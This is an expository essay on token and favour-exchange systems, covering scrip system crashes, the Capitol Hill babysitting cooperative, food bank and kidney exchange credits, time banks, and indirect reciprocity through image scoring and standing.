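Whether a member can pay depends on how the tokens are spread across the group. Friedman and colleagues found that when all members use the same threshold, every possible division of the tokens among them is equally likely in the long run. Very uneven divisions are then rare, because few arrangements produce them. If 100 people share two tokens, there are 4,950 ways for two different people to hold one each and only 100 ways for one person to hold both. In a large group, the share of members holding each number of tokens settles and then hardly changes. Friedman and colleagues simulated a group of 1,000 members who each started with either no tokens or five, and after about three requests per member, the shares were very close to their long-run values.

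Individual members still run out. In the example, the threshold rule gives the following results for a large group in which somebody is always free to help:

| Tokens per member | Members work until they hold | Requests that fail because the asker has no token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 32% |
| 3 | 8 | 19% |
| 3.5 | 7 | 13% |
| 3.9 | 6 | 6% |
| 4 | nobody works | all requests fail |

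When tokens are scarce, many members have none when they need help, and willing helpers wait for someone who can pay. With more tokens, fewer members run out, and those who do can earn a new one sooner because more people can pay and fewer compete for the work. Since reserves are easier to refill, members also stop working once they have saved a smaller number of tokens, which leaves more for everyone else.

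An average of four tokens per member is too many. If everyone worked until they had six, jobs would be so easy to get that each member would do better to stop at five. If everyone stopped at five, each would do better to stop at four. But if everyone stopped at four, they would soon all hold exactly four tokens and nobody would work. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2007), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, call this a monetary crash. They prove that adding tokens makes members better off up to a sharp limit on the number per member, beyond which the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody helps.

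A group that doubles in size needs twice as many tokens, because the number per member is what matters. Early calculations by Friedman and colleagues suggest that the best number per member is higher when members are more patient. Kash and colleagues advise whoever runs the system to keep adding tokens until it is about to crash. This is risky for anyone who does not know exactly how patient the members are. In the example, the group meets 81 per cent of requests with a cautious 3 tokens per member, 94 per cent with 3.9, and none with 4.

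The advice also assumes that each asker has many possible helpers. Xu and colleagues match each asker with one other member, so a request can fail for two reasons: the asker has no token, or the helper already has enough. If everyone works until they hold K tokens, the best supply is K/2 per member, and help takes place in (K/(K + 1))² of meetings. That is 56 per cent for K = 3 and 77 per cent for K = 7. But members may not want to work up to the K that a designer has in mind, and a higher threshold with fewer than K/2 tokens per member can do better than any equilibrium with exactly K/2. Members who are patient enough can get arbitrarily close to helping at every meeting. Xu and colleagues reach this result differently from the earlier papers, many of whose proofs they found "mysterious (at least to us)".

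### Altruists, hoarders and the poorest volunteer

Tokens can become pointless if a group has enough altruists, members who help anyone who asks and want nothing in return. Friedman and colleagues consider a network in which members can each answer 1 per cent of requests, want one file a day, lose a tenth as much by answering a request as they gain from having their own answered, and value the future almost as much as the present. With 1,146 altruists, only one request in 100,000 would go unanswered, so nobody else would have a reason to answer requests for tokens, however large the network.

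Kash and colleagues (2007) find that a smaller number of altruists has the same effect as adding tokens. Other members benefit until the system crashes, and can then be worse off than if there had been no altruists. In the example with 3.5 tokens each, members meet seven requests in eight and gain 3 − 1 = 2 from each, so the average gain per request is 1.75. If altruists answer half of all requests, members need their tokens half as often, so a reserve lasts twice as long and 3.5 tokens per member is too many. The other members stop working, and the average gain falls to 1.5, because they gain 3 from half of their requests and nothing from the rest. If tokens were withdrawn until 2.5 per member remained, members would again work whenever they held fewer than five, and the average gain would rise to 2.33.

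Hoarders, who collect tokens for their own sake, take them out of circulation, so more of the other members run out. The remedy is to issue more tokens. In theory hoarders also prevent crashes, because they always accept another token. Kash and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice, since people probably hoard only what they think is scarce.

A group can give each job to the volunteer with the fewest tokens instead of choosing at random. Johnson, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2014) studied this rule and, according to Sentenac, Yang and Yu (2026) in *When do token systems stabilize?*, proved that no other way of choosing among volunteers does better when all members are alike. This makes sense because every failed request in the table comes from someone with no tokens, so a volunteer with none needs the job more than one with six. *The Power of Two in Token Systems* applies the same rule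 to balances that may fall below zero, and finds that they stay near their starting point even if only two random members are available each time. The rule may also give members new ways to manipulate the system, which is partly why Kash and colleagues (2012) left such rules out of their model. For example, a member could keep some of her tokens under another name to be first in line for work.

### The Capitol Hill babysitting cooperative

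In the best-known token group, parents who worked on Capitol Hill in Washington, DC, paid each other for babysitting in coupons, each worth half an hour. Joan and Richard Sweeney described the group in an economics journal in 1977, and the economist Paul Krugman later made it famous.

Kash and colleagues (2007) retell the story. At one point many couples went out less and looked for more chances to babysit because they wanted to save coupons for a future evening out. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out, so the more they all tried to save, the fewer chances they had to earn. The cooperative tried several remedies, including a rule on how often couples must go out, but none worked. It then issued more coupons. Couples with a comfortable reserve were happy to spend, which made it easier for others to earn, and the babysitting market revived. The cooperative went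 on to issue too many coupons. Most couples felt rich, few wanted to give up an evening to earn more, and those who wanted to go out could not find a sitter.

Retellings differ on how the shortage began. Kash and colleagues attribute it to couples who wanted larger reserves of coupons, while Krugman blames the cooperative's dues, which members paid in coupons and which accidentally left too few in circulation. Either cause would produce the same slump, and extra coupons would end it. Krugman also describes the failed rule more specifically, as requiring each couple to go out at least twice a month.

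The glut fits the model well. The price was fixed at one coupon per half hour, and couples who had all the coupons they needed stopped volunteering. The shortage fits less well. In the model, a member with a token always spends it when she wants a favour, so requests fail only because some members have no tokens left. In the cooperative, couples who still had coupons stayed at home. The difference arises because every request in the model is worth the same, while real evenings out vary in value. A couple with two coupons left may skip the cinema so that they can attend a wedding. Kash and colleagues (2012) expect that if requests varied in value, members would have a separate threshold for each kind and would forgo minor favours when short of tokens. This would make a shortage worse than the table suggests, because couples who save their coupons also give others fewer chances to earn them.

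A rule that forces couples to go out counteracts their wish to keep a reserve of coupons but does not remove it. A couple with few coupons has to spend them on evenings out that it does not much want, and is then even keener to rebuild its reserve.

The story illustrates the models more than it tests them, because it concerns only one group and the economists who first told it were making a point about monetary policy. Kash and colleagues (2007) listed a test on a working token system as future work.

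### Tokens for food banks

A cooperative that fixes the price of a favour has to get the number of tokens right. Kash and colleagues expect that if prices could move, too many tokens would cause inflation rather than a crash, since a helper who would not work for one token might work for three. They still prefer fixed prices in many cases, because bargaining takes time and floating prices can bring speculation, booms and busts.

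The American charity Feeding America distributes donated food to local food banks across the United States. In 2005 it replaced a queue with an internal currency and prices that vary. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the system, describes it in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022). Each food bank receives an allowance of "shares", which is larger if it serves more people in need. Food banks use their shares to bid for truckloads of food in daily auctions. The charity then redistributes the spent shares among all the food banks, again according to need.

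Like babysitting coupons, these shares are worthless outside the group, but they differ in almost every other respect. A food bank gets them without having to help another food bank, so they are not a record of past help. They let food banks show what they want. One that already has plenty of potatoes can save its shares for cereal, which the queue did not allow. A shortage like the one on Capitol Hill is unlikely, because spent shares return to everybody and a food bank does not have to wait for a customer to get more. If there are too many shares, bids go up, but the food still arrives, since it comes from donors who are not paid in shares. The system has to settle who gets what, but it does not have to get people to give, as the babysitters' coupons did.

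### Whether token users can spread

In all these models, the members already accept tokens. Ferraciolli, Renzini and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil's Dung?*, ask whether the habit of working for tokens could spread in a population where other people behave differently. They simulated 500 individuals, a fifth of whom followed each of five strategies:

- always help;
- never help;
- help those who have not refused you (direct reciprocity);
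- help those with a good record of helping others (indirect reciprocity);
- help those who can pay you a token.

Everyone started with the same number of tokens or, when tokens were scarce, a random part of the population started with one each. At every step, each individual met a random partner and decided whether to help. Then one randomly chosen individual could switch strategy, and was more likely to adopt a strategy whose followers had just done well. Ferraciolli and colleagues tried 117 combinations of benefit and token supply, running each 100 times for 30,000 steps.

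Token users took over in most cases, even when only a quarter of the population had received a token and even when help was worth just 1.25 times its cost. At the start, almost everyone could pay, so token users helped nearly everyone. But only token users ask for tokens, so they gradually collected them. Once the other individuals had none left, token users helped only each other. This excluded both refusers and those who always help, who had run out because they gave help without asking for payment.

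Unconditional helpers can spread by luck among tit-for-tat players, but not among token users, who exclude them. There they do worse than everyone else because they keep giving help but no longer receive it. When Ferraciolli and colleagues turned half of an established population of token users into refusers, the population soon recovered.

Token users did well early on partly because reciprocators kept helping them for a while after they had stopped returning the help. Token users had earned a good reputation while everyone could still pay. However, they also won when Ferraciolli and colleagues left out both kinds of reciprocator.

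When tokens were scarce, token users took over the population, but most requests for help failed because the person asking had no token. Adding tokens raised the share of requests that were met, to nearly 100 per cent at best. When the supply was very large and the benefit of help was only about twice its cost, refusers could survive and help became fragile. When the benefit was many times the cost, even a very large supply did no harm.

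A glut of tokens does harm in this simulation because refusers start out with tokens they never earned. An individual needs about one favour per step, so a refuser with 500 tokens can keep getting help for about 500 steps, which is also the average time between one individual's chances to switch strategy. By the time he runs out, others may have copied him. Tokens are therefore evidence of past help only after refusers have spent their initial stock. Unlike members of a babysitting circle, token users in this simulation never decide that they have enough, so a glut does not cause the kind of crash that Kash and colleagues describe.

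The simulation favours tokens because nobody can forge or steal one, payment never fails, and token users make up at least a fifth of the population from the start. A lone token user among refusers would help anyone who had a token and collect tokens that nobody else would accept, so the result does not explain how token use gets started.

### When members join and leave

Most of these models assume a fixed membership. In real groups, people join with no history and leave with whatever tokens they hold, and both change the number of tokens per member.

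Giving tokens to newcomers invites abuse, because someone can spend them, leave, and join again under another name. Friedman and colleagues suggest giving newcomers nothing, so that they have to work before they can ask for anything. This suits an online network in which new members have files to share from the first day, but it is much less suitable for a family with a newborn baby, who may need help before they can give any.

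If newcomers bring no tokens, the same tokens are shared among more people. Friedman and colleagues would adjust the price instead of the supply. Suppose 100 members share 350 tokens and 25 more people join. The average falls from 3.5 tokens to 2.8, and cutting the price of a favour by a fifth has the same effect as restoring the average to 3.5. In a growing group the price can only fall, so nobody gains by putting off work until the price is higher. In a shrinking group the price would have to rise, so members might put off work.

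Departures are harder to deal with. A member who leaves with six tokens has done favours for which she will never be repaid. If she knows in advance that she is moving away, she will stop working and spend her tokens, which then stay in the group. If 13 of the 100 members do this, the remaining 87 hold all 350 tokens, an average of slightly more than four each. In the running example, that is enough to stop everyone from working, so the group can collapse even though the members who stayed have not changed.

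Hu (2024) presented a design for this problem in which smart contracts, simple programs on a shared ledger, issue the tokens, calculate their value and adjust their total number as people come and go. Sentenac and colleagues summarise a later version by Hu, Wan and Yin (2026), which limits how many tokens a member can hold. Members pay or receive real money when they reach a limit or leave. Under these rules there is an equilibrium in which members always trade. Departing members no longer lose their savings, so they have no reason to stop working beforehand, and members at the upper limit can still gain by helping.

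This solution brings money back in, though in a limited role. Many of the neighbours Ellickson studied in Shasta County disliked even that much use of cash. An online network of strangers may accept it more readily than a circle of parents who chose coupons because they did not want to pay each other.

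## When favour balances stay bounded

Members of a babysitting circle stop volunteering once they hold enough tokens. Suppose instead that everyone always helps when asked, whatever their balance of favours. Who needs help and who is free to give it still depends on chance, so at any moment some members will have given more than they have received. These differences may even out over time or keep growing.

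Large credits and large debts can both stop people giving. If Ann is 40 favours ahead, it will take her years to use the help she is owed, so another credit is worth almost nothing to her now. If Ben is 40 behind and still gets help, he has no reason to repay his debt. If the group refuses to help him until he has repaid it, he may leave instead.

A group's favour balances are bounded when they all return to zero together after a finite number of requests on average, a property called positive recurrence. Equivalently, large balances stay rare however long the group has existed.

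The words "on average" matter, as the example of the two friends who never refuse each other shows. If a fair coin decides which of them does each favour, they are certain to be level again eventually. But there is an 8 per cent chance that they will not have been level once in the first 100 favours, and a 0.8 per cent chance that they will not have been in the first 10,000. Long waits are rare, but so long that the average wait is infinite, so the friends' balance is not bounded.

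### One helper or two

Ashlagi, Kerimov, Tamuz and Zhao study a whole group of this kind in *The Power of Two in Token Systems*. Everyone starts with a balance of zero and may go below it, so nobody goes without help for lack of tokens. At each step, a random member needs a favour and a small number of random members are free to do it. The helper gains a token and the asker loses one. The picks are independent, so the asker can be among those free to help. If the job goes to her, she does it herself and no token changes hands.

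If only one member is free to help each time someone asks, Ann's balance is a random walk, as likely to go up as down wherever it is now. In a group of 50 where each member asks about once a month, it will typically be about 5 favours away from zero after a year, 15 after ten years and nearly 50 after a century. In any group of four or more, there is a chance that the members' balances will never all be zero at the same time again.

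Having more people free does not solve this unless the balances influence who helps. If all 50 members are free every time and the group picks one at random, Ann's balance behaves just as it did before.

Favour balances can stay bounded with very little influence over who helps. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that when all members are alike, it is enough that two random members are free each time and the one with the lower balance helps. In their simulation of 50 members, a member's balance was within one favour of zero 62 per cent of the time, within two 86 per cent, within three 95 per cent and within four 98 per cent. Computer scientists have found a similar effect in queues, which stay much shorter if each customer looks at two random queues and joins the shorter one.

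To see why this works, suppose Ann is further behind than anyone else. In every 50 requests, she makes about one and is picked as one of the two candidates for about two, and she always gets the job when picked. Her balance therefore rises about twice as often as it falls. If she is instead far ahead, she gets a job only when the other free member picked is at least as far ahead, which hardly ever happens.

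This also determines how balances are spread in a large group. The total number of tokens that members hold in excess of two each rises by one when someone with at least two tokens helps, which happens only if both free members have at least two. It falls by one when someone with at least three asks. In the long run these changes cancel out on average, so the share of members with at least three tokens must be the square of the share with at least two. The same relation holds at every other level. About 67 per cent of members have a balance of at least zero, 45 per cent at least one, 20 per cent at least two, 4 per cent at least three and only 0.2 per cent at least four.

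Debts are spread more widely than credits. About 33 per cent of members are at least one favour behind, 18 per cent at least two, 9 per cent at least three and 5 per cent at least four, so the share roughly halves with each additional favour owed. Under this rule almost nobody builds up a large credit, but a few members are well behind at any moment, even though everyone is willing to do favours.

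### Two people with different needs

With only two members, the exact condition is simple. Let p be the share of requests that come from Ann, and let q be the chance that any one pick of a free helper falls on her. For Ben the figures are 1 − p and 1 − q. If there are two picks each time, balances are bounded exactly when

q² < p and (1 − q)² < 1 − p.

When Ann is ahead, she has to help only if both picks fall on her, which has probability q². Her balance rises if she has to help and Ben is the one asking, with probability (1 − p)q². It drops if she asks and at least one pick falls on Ben, with probability p(1 − q²). A drop is more likely than a rise exactly when q² is less than p. The same reasoning for Ben gives the other half of the condition.

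Suppose that each pick is equally likely to fall on either of them, but Ann needs less help than Ben. The formula in the paper then gives these waiting times:

| Ann's share of requests | Average number of requests until they are level again |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 |
| 40% | 3.6 |
| 30% | 8.3 |
| 26% | 38 |
| 25% or less | infinite |

Ann and Ben's balance can stay bounded when Ben asks for favours more than twice as often as Ann, but not when he asks three times as often. Near the limit, the balance is still bounded but rarely zero.

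Any chance of a second helper is enough to keep favour balances bounded, but if the chance is small, they can take a long time to return to level. In an earlier version of *The Power of Two in Token Systems*, a second helper is picked only with some probability β. If Ann and Ben are alike, they take an average of 1 + 2/β requests to become level again, which is 3 requests if there is always a second pick, 21 if β is 10%, and 201 if β is 1%.

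Larger groups can also cope with unequal members, provided that those who ask more are also available more often. The earlier version includes a proof for the case where each member's share of the requests equals her share of the picks. In simulations of ten members, some of whom asked and were available ten times as often as others, the balances of every type of member stayed within four favours of zero about 98 per cent of the time.

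### What every subgroup needs

In a real group, not everyone can help everyone. A couple may trust only a few others with their baby, and someone without a car cannot drive anybody to hospital. Sentenac and colleagues therefore give each member her own set of possible helpers and her own probability that each one is free.

Their condition applies to every subgroup, from a single person to everyone but one. The chance that at least one subgroup member is free to help must be at least as large as the chance that the request comes from the subgroup. If the two are equal, balances can be bounded only if the subgroup is closed, meaning its members get help only from each other and never help anyone else.

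This is because tokens leave a subgroup whenever an outsider helps a member and enter it whenever a member helps an outsider. Even if the subgroup gets every job that one of its members is free to do, its total falls on average if its members ask for help more often than they get jobs. If the two are equally likely, the total wanders like the balance of the two friends with the coin. A subgroup whose members trade only with each other is harmless because its total never changes, so two babysitting circles in different towns could share one ledger.

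The condition also explains why it helps so much to have two available helpers instead of one. In a group where all members are alike, half of the members make half of the requests. With one random helper, someone from that half is free half of the time. The two shares are equal even though the subgroup is not closed, so balances spread out. With two random helpers, someone from that half is free 75 per cent of the time. A single member of a group of 50 makes 2 per cent of the requests and is free just under 4 per cent of the time. In general, a share x of the members makes a share x of the requests, and at least one of them is free with probability 2x − x², which is larger than x whenever 0 < x < 1.

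### Why the poorest should serve

Sentenac and colleagues prove that if some rule that picks a helper from the free members based on current balances keeps balances bounded, then always picking the free member with the lowest balance does too.

The proof uses half the sum of the squared balances as a measure of their spread. When an asker with balance x receives a favour from a helper with balance y, this measure changes by y − x + 1. Suppose Ann has 5 tokens and asks for help. If Carla, who is at −2, does the favour, the measure falls by 6. If Dan, who is at 4, does it, the measure stays the same. Choosing the helper with the lowest balance therefore reduces the spread as much as possible at every step.

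It remains to show that the spread shrinks on average when the balances are far apart. Suppose the members are lined up from lowest balance to highest, with a gap between two neighbours. Under the rule, somebody below the gap helps whenever anybody below it is free. By the subgroup condition, members below the gap help more often than they ask, so on average tokens flow down across the gap.

Let ε be the smallest margin by which any subgroup that is not closed meets the condition. Adding up all the gaps shows that the helper's balance is on average lower than the asker's by at least ε times the distance between the highest and lowest balances. Once that distance is more than 1/ε, the measure falls on average. Only finitely many arrangements of balances have a measure below any given level, so the group keeps returning to this finite set, and from there its balances return to zero in finite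 expected time.

If a subgroup fails the condition, its total balance drifts down or wanders under any rule for choosing who serves. So if a group's balances spread out even when the available member with the lowest balance always serves, choosing differently among the same people won't solve the problem. More members have to be available, or members have to be available to different people.

### A hub with too many neighbours

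Small changes in who can help whom can matter. Sentenac and colleagues give the example of a star network. Suppose Carla knows four people who do not know each other. All five ask equally often, and each time two picks are made at random from among the asker and the people the asker knows.

On average, 100 of every 125 requests come from the four neighbours. Both picks fall on Carla in a quarter of these, so she has to help 25 times. She makes the other 25 requests herself, and at least one of the four is free in 24 of them. Carla therefore gives at least 25 favours and gets back at most 24, so her credit will grow for ever. The subgroup condition fails because the four make 100/125 of the requests, but at least one of them is free for only 99/125.

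With only three neighbours, the balances are bounded. In every 64 requests, Carla has to help 12 times and the others can repay her up to 15 times. The three neighbours make 48/64 of all requests, and at least one of them is free for 51/64 of all requests. The margin is at least 3/64 for every other subgroup too. The pull back towards zero is therefore certain to work once the highest and lowest balances are more than about 21 apart.

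With four neighbours, the failure is slow. If each of the five asks once a week, Carla moves ahead by about two favours a year. The friends could easily go a decade without noticing, or might move away first.

The example also depends on people sometimes managing alone. If the neighbours never could, Carla would have to meet all their requests, and even with two neighbours she would give two favours for every one she could get back.

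### Communities and isolated members

Checking every subgroup is impractical in a large network, because a group of just 50 people has about 10¹⁵ of them. Sentenac and colleagues therefore study large random networks in which people belong to communities, and the chance that two people can help each other depends on their communities. Babysitting cooperatives that organise requests in separate sections have this kind of structure, as do hospitals that mostly work with nearby partners. Balances in these networks stay bounded unless whole communities or one isolated member have too few opportunities to help.

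A large babysitting circle can have too few opportunities to balance favours. Suppose 80 per cent of members are young families and 20 per cent are retired couples, all ask equally often, and two members are free for each request. When a young family asks, each free member has a one-third chance of being another young family and a two-thirds chance of being a retired couple, so at least one young family is free 56 per cent of the time. When a retired couple asks, each free member has an 80 per cent chance of being a young family, so at least one is free 96 per cent of the time. Overall, at least one young family is free for only 64 per cent of requests, although young families make 80 per cent of them. In every 100 requests, the retired couples must give the young families about 36 favours and can get back at most 19, so no rule for choosing sitters will balance favours between the two groups.

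A single member can have the same problem if she knows few people and each of them knows many others, because they will rarely pick her as a possible helper. Suppose Ann knows k people, each of whom knows D people. If each requester picks two possible helpers, Ann is picked for about 2k/D requests for each one she makes, so she can repay her debts only if k is more than half of D. With three picks, k only has to be more than a third of D.

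In a large enough random network, somebody will be unlucky and know unusually few people. Sentenac and colleagues calculate how many acquaintances people need on average so that even this person can keep up. Write the average as λ ln n, where n is the number of members and ln is the natural logarithm. When there are d picks and no communities, λ must exceed

1 / (1 − (1 + ln d)/d).

This is about 6.5 for two picks and 3.3 for three. In a network of 1,000 people, each person needs about 45 acquaintances with two picks and 23 with three, although the formula is exact only as n goes to infinity. Connecting everybody by some chain of acquaintances takes only about 7 each. A third available helper roughly halves the number of people each member needs to know.

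If the average number of acquaintances grows more slowly than ln n, a large network will always contain members whose favour balances cannot stay bounded. If it grows faster, isolated members stop being a problem and only the balance between communities matters.

### Credits for kidneys

Many patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but is not a match. Exchange platforms pair them with others in the same position, so that each patient gets a kidney from the other's donor. Some patients and donors are harder to match than others. For example, donors with blood type O are in short supply, so patients who need one wait longer. Swaps between an easy pair and a hard pair are the most valuable because they help patients who would otherwise have little chance of a match.

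American hospitals choose which of their patient-donor pairs to send to a national kidney exchange platform, and they often match the easy pairs with each other and send the rest. In *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019) found that hospitals arrange most exchange transplants themselves, and estimated that fixing the market's failures could increase transplants by 30 to 63 per cent. They attribute the problem partly to platforms rewarding hospitals poorly for sending patients and donors.

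The National Kidney Registry, one of these platforms, introduced credits, which a hospital earns by contributing an easy pair and spends when the platform matches one of its hard pairs. The registry sets the value of each type of pair and has adjusted the values with experience.

A hospital that brings an easy pair counts as doing a favour to the hospital whose hard pair gets the match. Several hospitals may have a suitable hard pair waiting, so the platform has to choose which one receives the favour. Giving it to the hospital that is furthest ahead is the mirror image of giving a job to the member who is furthest behind, and the same mathematics applies.

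Ashlagi and colleagues tested this rule in a simulation with registry data on 1,881 pairs from 84 hospitals. Each day, one pair drawn at random from the data arrived. If it could swap with a waiting pair, it did, and if several partners were possible, the rule chose the one whose hospital had contributed most. Otherwise the new pair waited, and each waiting pair had a 1 in 365 chance of leaving each day. After 100,000 days, or about 274 years, 74 of the 84 hospitals had balances within 30 favours of zero. When the simulation chose partners at random instead, balances spread much further and did not return towards zero.

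The rule often had several partners to choose from, because pairs that could match on arrival had at least two possible partners 67 per cent of the time, and about seven on average. It could not keep balances small at the other ten hospitals. Seven were more than 30 favours ahead, and six of these had between one and five pairs in the data. Those six had only easy-to-match pairs, which matched at once, so the platform never had a hard-to-match pair of theirs to match in return. The seventh had 28 pairs, with far more easy ones than is usual for its size. The other three hospitals were more than 30 favours behind because almost all of their pairs were hard to match. Each of these ten hospitals fails the subgroup condition on its own.

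The simulation assumes that hospitals send all their easy pairs, so it does not test whether credits make them do so. The small hospitals with a lasting credit would have the least reason to keep sending them. To motivate these hospitals, credits would have to be usable for something other than matching a hard pair.

### Bounded balances and willingness

All these results are limited to the case where everyone helps whenever the rule picks them. Under the rules as described, a member who always refused would keep falling further into debt and still get help. Ashlagi and colleagues regard bounded balances as a necessary condition for cooperation, and their main model does not include the decision whether to help.

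They suggest that a group could refuse help to anyone whose debt passes some limit. This works much better when balances are bounded. In a large group where the poorer of two free members serves, a willing member is ten or more favours behind less than 0.1 per cent of the time, while someone who asks once a month and never helps reaches that debt in ten months. A limit of ten would therefore catch shirkers and almost nobody else. With one randomly chosen helper in the group of 50, about a quarter of willing members would be past that limit after ten years, and the group could not tell them from shirkers by their balances.

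A debt limit gives members a reason to stay out of debt, but a member who is in credit may still prefer not to help, as in other token systems. Johnson, Simchi-Levi and Sun studied a model where many members are available to help each time. They showed that members will always help under the poorest-serves rule if the group can punish refusals.

Bounded balances also make a group more attractive to cautious people, though less so than Ashlagi and colleagues claim. Over a fixed number of requests, Ann's expected gain is the same whether one or two members are free each time, but with one she may happen to give far more than she gets. They argue that with two, the variance of her total gain stops growing, so that even a very cautious person would join for a long enough period. In fact the variance keeps growing, because her gain depends on both her balance, which is bounded, and the number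 of times she needs help, which is not. With b = 3 and c = 1, it grows about 60 per cent more slowly than with one random helper.

### Time banks

Time banks are token groups whose members earn the same credit for an hour of any kind of work, from gardening to giving computer lessons. The American law professor Edgar Cahn developed the idea in the 1980s to fight poverty. Many time banks go dormant after a few years, and the ones that last often have many inactive members.

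The records of a time bank in southern Germany show how this can happen even though its rules limit balances. The time bank dates from the late 1990s and has about 100 registered members. Members may owe at most 5 hours and hold at most 50 hours of credit, and newcomers have to earn something before they can spend. Between 2010 and 2017, 192 people took part in nearly 4,500 exchanges of services and goods, not counting work for the time bank itself. The number of exchanges rose until about 2013 and then fell.

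Most of the activity depended on a few people. Only 13 members were at the centre of the exchanges for most of the period, and another 26 took part loyally but only now and then. Many others were very active at first but drifted to the margins, and the largest group tried the time bank briefly and left. Too few newcomers replaced them. The average age of members rose from 43 in 2000 to 56 in 2018.

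Limits on debt and credit do not replace members who leave, and the models of bounded balances assume that nobody leaves. Some of those who left early may have known too few people to earn credits, like the isolated member of a random network. The records are not enough to tell whether this happened, because they show who traded with whom but not who was free to help.

A time bank that closes after a few years may still have done what its members wanted. *Beyond Longevity, A life-cycle approach to time banks* (2024) disputes the habit of measuring success by size and survival, and points to the many benefits that time banks have brought to their communities.

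## Reputations that everyone shares

Unlike a stock of tokens, a reputation does not run out when its owner needs a lot of help, but it depends on what others know and think about her. In the simplest case, public assessment, everyone shares one opinion of each person. In a small village where news travels fast, everybody knows that Ann sat up all night with a sick neighbour and that Ben pretended to be out.

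The biologist Richard Alexander argued in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987) that moral systems are "systems of indirect reciprocity", in which people continually assess each other by how they treat third parties. *The basis of morality* (Sigmund, 2013) describes two ways in which Alexander thought help could return to the giver. In the first, Ann helps Ben, Ben helps Carla, and Carla helps Ann. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed such circles in 1989 and found them fragile, because a single refusal breaks them. In the second, Carla sees Ann help Ben and therefore chooses Ann as a partner for direct reciprocity, helping Ann and later receiving help in return. Sigmund points out that this second route still works if Ann and Carla never meet again, because Dan, who saw Carla help Ann, can help Carla.

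### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, tested this last version. In their simulation, each of 100 individuals has a public score that starts at zero. From time to time, one random individual gets a chance to help another. Helping raises the helper's score by one and refusing lowers it by one, while the recipient's score stays the same. Each individual has a cut-off and helps anyone whose score is at least that high. Those with the lowest cut-off help everybody, and those with the highest help nobody.

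Each generation had 125 chances to help, so an individual took part 2.5 times on average and almost never met the same partner twice. Help gave the recipient ten times what the helper gave up. At the end of a generation, individuals left offspring in proportion to what they had earned. The first generation had a random mix of cut-offs. After 150 generations nearly everyone had a cut-off of zero, and by generation 166 everyone did. Individuals with this cut-off helped newcomers and anyone who had helped at least as often as refused.

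Cooperation depended on individuals considering the recipient's score. When Nowak and Sigmund let them consider only their own, they helped at fewer than 0.1 per cent of opportunities. When only about ten onlookers saw each decision, individuals could hold different opinions of the same person, and cooperation then became less common in larger groups. Individuals with cooperative cut-offs made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100.

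Cooperation did not last, however, when one offspring in a thousand received a random cut-off. The simulation then cycled endlessly. Discriminators, who help people in good standing and refuse people in bad standing, replaced refusers. Unconditional helpers then became common among the discriminators, and refusers returned to exploit these helpers.

### What a good name is worth

In a simpler version with only two reputations, good and bad, we can calculate what a person gains by helping. Suppose that everyone is a discriminator and that, in each round, Ann is equally likely to be the person who can help or the person who needs help. People learn something new about her only when she can help, so her reputation, good or bad, lasts until her next chance to do so.

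Before that chance comes, she may need help several times or not at all. The average is exactly once. Each time, a good name brings her a favour worth b that a bad name would not. If V is the value of a good name compared with a bad one, then

V = ½(b + V), so V = b.

In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) derive this result for every way of judging that ignores the giver's previous reputation. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ann gives up 1 to help and gains a reputation worth 3.

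The calculation assumes that rounds go on indefinitely. If another round follows only with probability w, V falls to wb/(2 − w). At w = 0.9 a good name is worth 2.45, and at w = 0.5 it is worth 1, which just equals the cost of helping. In this example, giving is therefore worthwhile only if there are more than two rounds on average. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, where b was ten times c, the same formula gives a threshold of about 1.2 rounds.

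Information matters in the same way. Suppose that people know someone's name only with probability q and otherwise assume that it is good. A good name then makes a difference only in a share q of cases, so even with unlimited rounds helping pays only if qb > c, that is, if

q > c/b.

Sigmund quotes a colleague's remark that direct reciprocity needs a face and indirect reciprocity needs a name. Nowak and Sigmund point out that the condition for indirect reciprocity resembles Hamilton's rule, under which animals help relatives if the degree of relatedness exceeds c/b. The chance of knowing someone's reputation takes the place of relatedness.

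### The price of refusing

Discriminators keep refusers in check by refusing to help them, but under image scoring they lose their own good name by doing so. Suppose Ben has a bad name because he once forgot to help. If Carla helps him, she gives up 1 and has a good name worth 3. If she refuses, she keeps the 1 but has a bad name. She is therefore better off by 2 if she helps him, although she is supposed to refuse. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein raised this objection in 2001. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, showed that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once people make errors.

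No adjustment of the scores removes the problem as long as people judge only the act. Let H be the chance of having a good name after helping, R the chance after refusing, and V the value of a good name. Helping costs c and brings a gain of (H − R)V. If people look only at what Carla did, this gain is the same whoever needed her help. It would have to be greater than c for helping good people to be strictly best and less than c for refusing bad people to be strictly best, which is impossible.

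This rules out evolutionary stability for discriminators, because Glynatsi and colleagues prove that a way of acting is evolutionarily stable exactly when it is the only best choice for every combination of the two people's reputations. If (H − R)V is greater than c, unconditional helpers do better than discriminators. Once everybody helps unconditionally, a good reputation brings no benefit, so people do better by refusing to help.

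The only remaining possibility is that the two sides are exactly equal. People could arrange this by forgiving a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, as in generous tit-for-tat, which is two thirds in the example. Helping and refusing then always give the same payoff. Discriminating is an equilibrium because no one gains by doing anything else, but other behaviours can still become common by chance.

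Errors reduce cooperation even if everyone keeps discriminating. Suppose the public gets each judgement wrong with a small probability μ. If a share h of people have good names, discriminators help in a share h of cases. After the next round of judgements, the share with good names is (1 − μ)h + μ(1 − h). This equals h only when h is one half, so half of all requests eventually fail, and rarer errors only slow the decline. Each mistaken bad name leads to a refusal, which gives the refuser a bad name, which leads to another refusal.

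### Justified refusals

The obvious remedy is to excuse people who refuse someone with a bad reputation. Under a rule called standing, people in good standing lose it only by refusing someone else in good standing, and people in bad standing regain it by helping. Carla can now save 1 by refusing Ben without harming her reputation. Panchanathan and Boyd found that cooperation under this rule is evolutionarily stable even with errors.

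Stern judging is a stricter rule, under which people earn a good name by helping someone good or refusing someone bad, and a bad name by doing the opposite. If Ben has a bad name and Carla helps him out of pity, her neighbours think worse of her.

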